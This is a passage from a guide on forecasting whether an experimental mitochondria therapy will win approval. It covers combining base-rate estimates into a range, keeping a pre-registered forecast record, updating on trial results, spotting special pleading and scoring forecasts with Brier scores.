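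The main weakness of using experts this way is that nothing corrects the forecast if all of them are too optimistic. Independent experts have usually read the same papers, so five similar answers may contain the same mistake. Their answers are most useful alongside the other estimates.

### From the estimates to a range

| Method | Chance of eventual approval |
|---|---|
| Stages, with experts judging phase II | 2% to 14% |
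| Weighted classes | 6% to 15% |
| Ten earlier failures | 5% to 8% |
| New types of drug in the 2000s | about 3% |

The estimates run from 2% to 15%, with the middle at about 7%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them use the same 2011–2020 success rates for all drugs. The range shows how much the answer varies with reasonable choices. It does not have a 95% chance of containing the true figure.

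A forecast also needs a deadline, or nobody can score it as wrong. Suppose the company starts phase I in January 2027 and the forecast is for approval by the end of 2038. Nine years to approval is optimistic, and safety problems delayed gene therapy by many years, so the forecaster guesses that a quarter of eventual approvals would come too late. That lowers the range to about 2–11% and the middle estimate to 5%.

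The range of estimates may be enough to decide. A funder who needs at least a 20% chance of success should decline, whichever method they prefer. A funder who needs at least 5% can't decide from these estimates, and would learn more from a small early trial than from arguing further about the weights.

### The record to keep

The forecaster should write all this down before the first results arrive. Here is what the record for the mitochondria might contain.

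| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast | US approval for this disease by 31 December 2038: 2% to 11%, scored as 5% |
| Classes and weights | All drugs 40%, new types in the 2000s 40%, rare-disease gene therapies 20% |
| Base rate | 8% from phase I (6% to 15% with other weights) |
| First adjustment | Down to 7%, because the stage-by-stage estimate was 6% and ten similar treatments failed |
| Second adjustment | Down to 5%, because a quarter of approvals may miss the deadline |
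| Early results | Passing phase I: up to 10%. Muscle samples would then move it to 25% or 4% |
| Scoring dates | Phase I by the end of 2029 (52%), approval by the end of 2038 |

The base rate entry should include the years it covers, because a reviewer in 2038 will need to know which published figure the forecaster used. The record includes a single number, 5%, only because a Brier score needs one. A reviewer can score the phase I forecast within three years.

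Passing phase I roughly doubles the forecast, because it removes a 48% chance of failing there. The company will also take muscle samples to see whether the new mitochondria still work after three months. Suppose they would still work in three-quarters of treatments that go on to succeed, but in only a quarter of those that fail. Finding working mitochondria would then triple the odds of success, raising a 10% forecast to 25%, while finding that they had stopped working would cut the odds to a third, lowering the forecast from 10% to 4%.

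The forecast before the samples must equal the average of the possible forecasts after them, weighted by the chance of each result. Good samples have about a 30% chance and would raise the forecast to 25%, while bad samples have about a 70% chance and would lower it to 4%. The average is 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 4%, or about 10%, which matches the forecast before the samples. If a team lists only results that would raise its forecast, it has either left out the bad ones or set the original forecast too low.

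An analysis can show which measurement would be most informative. When Zhou and colleagues varied the assumptions in their simulation, the results depended heavily on the compound's strength in living patients once safety limited the dose. If the compound were three times as strong in patients as in laboratory cells, at least 55% of patients would get the right balance even in the worst case. If it were a third as strong, fewer than half would, even in the best case. They concluded that the company needed a better laboratory test of strength early on.

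### Telling an exception from special pleading

Suppose the mitochondria team asks a reviewer to raise the forecast from 5% to 15%. The team points out that in seven of the ten earlier failures, the transferred parts stopped working within days, while its mitochondria lasted three months in pigs. It also agrees in writing that bad muscle samples would lower the forecast to 4%. This exception may be justified, because the team has named a cause of failure that its treatment might avoid, and the reviewer can check the claim against the ten cases.

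Another team asks for the same increase because its scientists are excellent and the earlier attempts were badly run. The reviewer can ask how many of the failed teams would have said the same. If most would have, these reasons can't justify a higher forecast, even if they are true.

If the muscle samples give disappointing results and the team says that doctors sampled the wrong muscle, the reviewer can check which muscle the team specified beforehand. Unless it was different from the one sampled, the forecast should fall to 4%. The team may still be right about the muscle, but it should record that as a new claim with a new test, and the old forecast should stay on file for scoring.

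After a disappointing trial, companies often find that the drug seemed to work in one group of patients. Hampson and colleagues suggest a discount for such findings and plan to investigate it. If the group was one of the three most plausible before the trial, the forecaster would cut the weight on the hoped-for effect to a third. The discount should be larger if the record shows that nobody had mentioned the group in advance.

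With enough records, a reviewer can also test the reasons teams give for raising their forecasts. Suppose 30 teams raised their forecasts from 10% to 25% because they had a new way of delivering a drug, and four succeeded. The original forecasts implied three successes and the raised ones seven or eight. If 25% were right, four or fewer teams would succeed about 10% of the time, so the result casts doubt on the reason but does not rule it out. Until more results are in, the reviewer could allow a much smaller increase for the new delivery method.

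The reviewer should be just as careful with successes. If regulators approve the mitochondria treatment by 2038, the team's 40% forecast will get a much better Brier score than the 5% forecast (0.36 against 0.90). But treatments with a 5% chance succeed one time in 20, so a single approval wouldn't show that 40% was justified. The reviewer should check whether the treatment worked for the reason the team gave, and whether other forecasts raised for that reason have done well.
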